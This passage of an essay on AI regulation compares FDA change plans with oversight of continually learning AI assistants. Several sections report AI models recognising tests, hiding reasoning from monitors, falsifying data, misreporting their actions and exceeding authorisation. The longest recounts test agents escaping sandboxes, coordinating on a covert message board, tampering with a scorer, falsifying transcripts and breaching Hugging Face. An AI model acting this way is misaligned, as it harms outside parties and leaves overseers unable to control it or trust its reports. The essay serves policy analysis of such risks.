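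A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In his own experiment, he found no more or less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others.

GPT-6 Astra shows how awareness can complicate a safety assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had both models continue each one with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

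Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of those runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI checked whether this explained the improvement by excluding every case in which either model seemed aware. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is reassuring, but it could exclude only cases where the awareness appeared in the written reasoning.

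Apollo found more awareness of being tested in its own tests of Astra. Across those tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

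A failure can also be hard to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated. The institute was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

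### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's monitorability is how well a person or, more often, another model can detect its misbehaviour from evidence such as its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. On several tests the difference largely disappeared when the two models wrote similar amounts, but on others Astra's reasoning still left out what had influenced its answer.

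Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Following such instructions is harmless in itself, but a model that can control its reasoning might be able to keep incriminating information out of it.

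OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit models without depending on their written reasoning.

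Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts were more worried that other companies would extend Astra's design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more work without writing anything down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

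OpenAI found that this control increased during reinforcement learning and is still investigating why. An assistant that keeps learning could change in the same way after release. Its change plan could therefore include monitorability as an acceptance criterion, with a limit on how far it may fall below the reference version's level. However, the developer would have to keep the monitor's judgement out of the reward. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a model that was penalised whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving learned to misbehave while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

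### What testing still finds

Researchers discovered most of the misbehaviour described above by testing models, which is a good reason not to dismiss tests. Repeating tests can also reveal unannounced changes. Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

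Testing has also stopped a release. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 launch in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

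Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI's decision resembles the FDA's treatment of a failed update, because the company withheld the new version for missing the standard on some measures even though it did better on others.

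Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will keep the same base model, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. That training could make the model honest about its actions generally, or only in situations that resemble the training. Telling these two outcomes apart requires tests that the training didn't include. OpenAI built some of the tests for the original Astra only after its training finished. In one, Sol tried to get around a restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

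A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, since a model can pass for several reasons. The faults testers find don't show how many they missed. An OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare server weeks before anyone at the company knew. When an assistant keeps learning, each discovered fault tends to become training material, which makes the test that found it less informative about the next version. Such a system still needs regular testing, but a long series of passes is weaker evidence than it would be for a medical device.

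### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine also accepts treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. To approve a drug, the FDA requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and evidence that it is safe enough for its purpose, but the company doesn't have to explain how it works. A regulator could similarly approve an AI system that performed well in good trials, whatever was happening inside it.

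This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject a model merely because its workings are obscure. But lithium acts the same whether or not a patient is in a trial, and every batch contains the same substance. A frontier model may recognise a test and behave differently, and an assistant that updates its weights every week is in effect a slightly different model each time.

Drug trials can also mislead when they measure a proxy. Doctors once gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because earlier tests showed that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats linked to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then measured deaths. According to its 1991 results, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

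For AI, the nearest equivalent to measuring deaths is to compare real users of the new and reference versions over a long period. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem in such a comparison because the model is in ordinary use. The comparison could still miss a goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances, and its results would apply only to the versions people used at the time. The argument from drugs is therefore much stronger for a fixed model with a long record than for one that keeps learning.

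### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might provide evidence that behavioural tests can't. Samuel Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of internal analysis, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth failed. It could only query the model, which is often all that outside auditors of commercial models can do.

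A developer checking an update can also compare it with the reference version, which makes some changes easier to see. Kaplan took his internal measurements with a method by Nghiem and colleagues (2026), which had distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three previously unseen kinds of data. The method detected the change in Qwen that was not visible in its answers when it used reasoning.

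But these measurements also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking measurement about twice as far as harmful advice then moved it, although the model didn't act more self-interested. An alarm based on that measurement alone would have stopped a good update. Methods developed on one kind of training can also fail on another. Li and colleagues found an internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

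A developer whose assistant learns every week could automatically run internal measurements on each update and send unusual updates for a full audit. It would need to recalibrate the measurements regularly, because the model would gradually move away from the version researchers designed them for. Even two copies that Kaplan trained on the same data from different random starting points differed by up to about a fifth of the full shift on some traits. A full audit can take people days or weeks, and its findings apply most directly to the weights they examined. The developer could keep those weights in service until the audit finished, but it would have to stop the assistant from learning in the meantime.

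## Who reviews changes, with what powers, and at what stage

If a developer stops its assistant from learning for several weeks so that auditors can examine it, the developer gives up improvements that its competitors may keep making. Some companies might do this voluntarily. For the rest, it matters who has the power to require it. The FDA can require a great deal of medical device makers, but its authority comes from statutes and regulations, not from its guidance on change plans.

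### What makes a device change plan binding

The Congressional Research Service describes the guidance as nonbinding. But by law, companies must supply evidence and get FDA authorisation before selling most moderate- and high-risk devices. Section 515C makes an exception only for changes consistent with an authorised plan, so a company that departs significantly from its plan may be selling an unauthorised product.

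Quality-system rules also require a company to review and test a design change, approve it before putting it into effect, and keep records. FDA inspectors can enter the company's premises and copy those records. FDA reviewers might never see an update made under a change plan, but an inspector can still discover that the company released it despite a failed test.

Inspectors usually start by listing the problems they found, and the FDA may then publish a warning letter. If the problems continue, the government can ask a federal court to seize the devices or issue an injunction against selling them. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. It can also withdraw an approval, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

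The effect of these powers depends on the agency's willingness to use them. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. Whoop disagreed and kept offering it, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new authority to monitor AI devices already in use, while some stakeholders think the existing law is flexible enough.

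### Powers over frontier developers in late 2026

No regulator in the United States or the European Union approves a frontier model's updates in advance.

| Rules | Who can inspect | Who can stop or withdraw a product | Largest fine | Who approves significant updates in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | FDA inspectors | The FDA and the courts | Depends on the offence; criminal penalties are possible | The FDA, individually or through a change plan |
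| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission, after release | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | No dedicated inspectors | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No dedicated inspectors, but a new state office receives disclosures | Nobody under this law | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Nobody |
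| White House accord | An outside auditor | The company itself | None | Nobody |

The European Commission's powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, come closest to the FDA's. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through its source code. It can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and fine the provider for refusing. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Under the Code of Practice, the provider sends the AI Office a safety report by the time of release and doesn't have to wait for a reply.

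The state laws mainly require disclosure. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which can show whether a company follows its own rules but don't give it permission to release a model. California's fine is $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

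President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

The companies have since proposed more. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what role governments would have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published his own legislative proposals a few hours earlier.

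OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. An assistant that became more capable by learning from its users how to reason better could therefore stay below a threshold based mainly on perplexity.

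### The debate over an FDA for AI

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Senate hearing that a new agency should license powerful AI and be able to revoke the licence. OpenAI later proposed shared technical standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend these standards as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or approval.

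In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation, in which a company must do a minimum amount of testing and the government decides whether to grant a licence based at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, because the regulated product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. Harm can also spread to people who never used the product, and many companies may share responsibility for it. They don't rule out approval regulation permanently, because better tests and experience with milder rules could make it workable.

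The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, doesn't take a position on whether to create a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review works best for specific applications, because a regulator can test whether the product does its job. It may be impossible to identify a general model's possible harms in advance, so the institute suggests learning from how financial regulators handle systemic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more optimistic about applying FDA-style review to general models. *Safe before sale* (2023), its report, recommends reviewing these models throughout their development, giving regulators direct access to the safety evidence and requiring developers to prove that their models are safe.

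Critics often object that governments lack the expertise to judge frontier models and can't match AI companies' salaries. AI Now replies that much of what we know about drugs exists because companies had to produce evidence to sell them. A similar rule might create expertise in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute also proposes that regulators hire outside evaluators. But the FDA's reviewers can rely on accepted trial designs, while no one yet has a dependable way to determine a model's goals, so a licensing agency would have to make decisions long before the science was mature.

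Drug and device companies pay fees that help fund FDA reviews. The fees give the agency more staff, but AI Now argues that they also give the industry leverage, because the FDA has to account to the companies for its budget. The Ada Lovelace Institute still recommends compulsory fees. Without them, an underfunded regulator might depend on the companies' own tests, which would also make it less independent. Legislators could reduce the industry's leverage by setting the fees and giving companies no part in negotiating the budget.

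Fees are only one route to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI Now also criticises the movement of staff between the FDA and industry, and acknowledges that regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Both problems could be worse in frontier AI, where a few companies employ many of the people qualified to review their models. An agency could restrict the jobs its reviewers take after they leave, but reviewers would then be harder to recruit.

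Critics worry most about delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Supporters reply that approval can help an industry by stopping one careless company from destroying trust in the rest. Deadlines for reviewers may reduce delay but can also cause problems. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review time. If it took that long over each update to an assistant that learns weekly, about twelve more updates would be waiting when it finished the first, and only something like a change plan could prevent this backlog.

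The FDA also asks whether a product works, which is hard to define for an assistant with no single job. AI Now sees the lack of agreed measures as a reason to regulate, because nobody can weigh harms against benefits without evidence of the benefits. A regulator could test the claims a company makes, such as that its assistant helps students learn. This would miss any uses the company makes no claims about, which may be most uses of a general model.

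AI Now finds that the FDA is most powerful before a product reaches the market, because a company can't make money from the product until it satisfies the agency. The agency's influence falls sharply after that, which is a serious weakness when a product changes every week. A change plan partly addresses this weakness by attaching conditions that last as long as the company keeps updating the product, but the company still has to start with a product it wants to sell.

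### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack alongside *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to find out how capable its models were. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software.

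Agents had been misusing Artifactory for months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and left their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity at about that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, a decision Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity made Artifactory crash, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed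 the cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents got back on the internet within about a day through a different flaw. They set up a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

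The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags straight away. Instead, one agent began assigning work to hundreds of others, who looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

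On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential credentials. Others then used a different flaw to run commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

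Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence connecting them to the attack. It informed Hugging Face, stopped the tests and disclosed the incident publicly the following day.

OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such unauthorised probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the attack.

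OpenAI regards the attack as an outlier caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and contact between agents. In its later tests, the instructions and tools it uses in ordinary products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. METR's investigation mostly covered 7–13 July and didn't check OpenAI's account of the months before.

### Why a release gate would have come too late

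An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. The company would have had no reason to seek approval for it, so a regulator that reviewed models before sale would not have known it existed. OpenAI did sell the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the attack ran without its usual safeguards, so a regulator that approved the product would have reviewed a different system from the one used in the attack.

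A company generally needs the FDA's approval before it can start a trial of a medical device that poses a significant risk to patients, and an ethics board must also review the trial. These rules protect the people who take part. They have little to cover while a prototype stays in the maker's laboratory, where it usually can't harm outsiders. An AI test can involve outsiders who haven't agreed to take part, as OpenAI's test did with Hugging Face. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a closer precedent because they control the work itself, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result.

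Internal use can cause harm too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. In August, it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

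Existing law covers this stage only partly. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its European and Californian obligations. It applies to internally used models only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its law doesn't give officials the power to stop a dangerous test.

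### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed an earlier review in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had discussed using them for decisions about development, which it took to include training, as well as deployment.

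*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review training runs. The training team has to explain how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also has to be ready to pause if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

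These checks would have applied to the training that made the Hugging Face attack more likely. A reviewer might have asked what would happen if agents received impossible tasks, or whether they could communicate through Artifactory. But the automatic pause might not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert and decided to let the test continue. A rule in OpenAI's August report would have been more useful, because under it staff are expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

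The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI extended its reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also says it has introduced safety cases, although in September it called fully rigorous ones an aspiration and doubted they could soon match those in aviation or nuclear power.

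Everyone who can veto a change works for OpenAI. Under the September guidelines, internal oversight bodies can see safety cases and auditors get enough access to check them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the later reviews. But OpenAI can change the procedure whenever it likes. A device maker also judges its own updates, but it does so under a plan that the FDA has authorised.

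Competition makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. InfoCom reports that the company described the pause as costly because it didn't know whether its competitors were following comparable standards. A legal requirement would reduce that cost by applying to OpenAI and its competitors alike.

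### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman said OpenAI would too. An evaluator present during training could have seen the June alert when it happened, instead of reading about it in August. But being present would have been enough only if the evaluator had access to the alert and someone was obliged to act on a warning.

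METR's investigation gives some idea of what such access is like. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report, including all but 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

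METR also admitted that it had considered how its report might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its findings, but any evaluator that depends on a company's invitation will have this problem. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that OpenAI's terms were too restrictive. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents.

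METR has called for more thorough independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. They could take weeks or months. Embedded evaluators might be able to start sooner because they would already know the company's systems.

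The nuclear industry has a stronger version of this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and moves them after several years so they don't become too close to the operator. They work for the government, so the plant's owner can't end their access or edit their reports. AI companies could give evaluators some of the same independence through contracts that guarantee access, freedom to publish and the right to report directly to a regulator, but only a law could prevent a company from cancelling the contract. InfoCom reported in September that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation.

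### When a model trains on its own users

OpenAI's three stages (research, internal use and external release) suit a model that stays fixed after release. A model that learns in use goes back into training after it is released. Cursor, for example, retrains Composer on customers' reactions about every five hours, so each update is both the result of a training run and a new release.

Learning from real work makes the earlier safeguards harder to apply. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A developer can still calculate new weights on isolated computers, but the behaviour the agent learns from happens on customers' systems and the internet. An agent in OpenAI's laboratory could earn a reward for finishing a task by bypassing a restriction. After release, an agent might do the same on someone else's network and be rewarded because the customer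 was satisfied. The harm would come before the training step, so a review of the next version would be too late to prevent it.

Senior leaders can't write, challenge and approve a separate safety case every five hours. They could instead approve one safety case for the whole learning process, much as the FDA authorises a change plan, and have software check each update.

A regulator would then need both the power to stop a system from learning and the power to withdraw it from use. If the system had already learned something dangerous, stopping further learning would leave that version in use. Withdrawal alone would not prevent the company from continuing to train an internal copy on the data it had collected.
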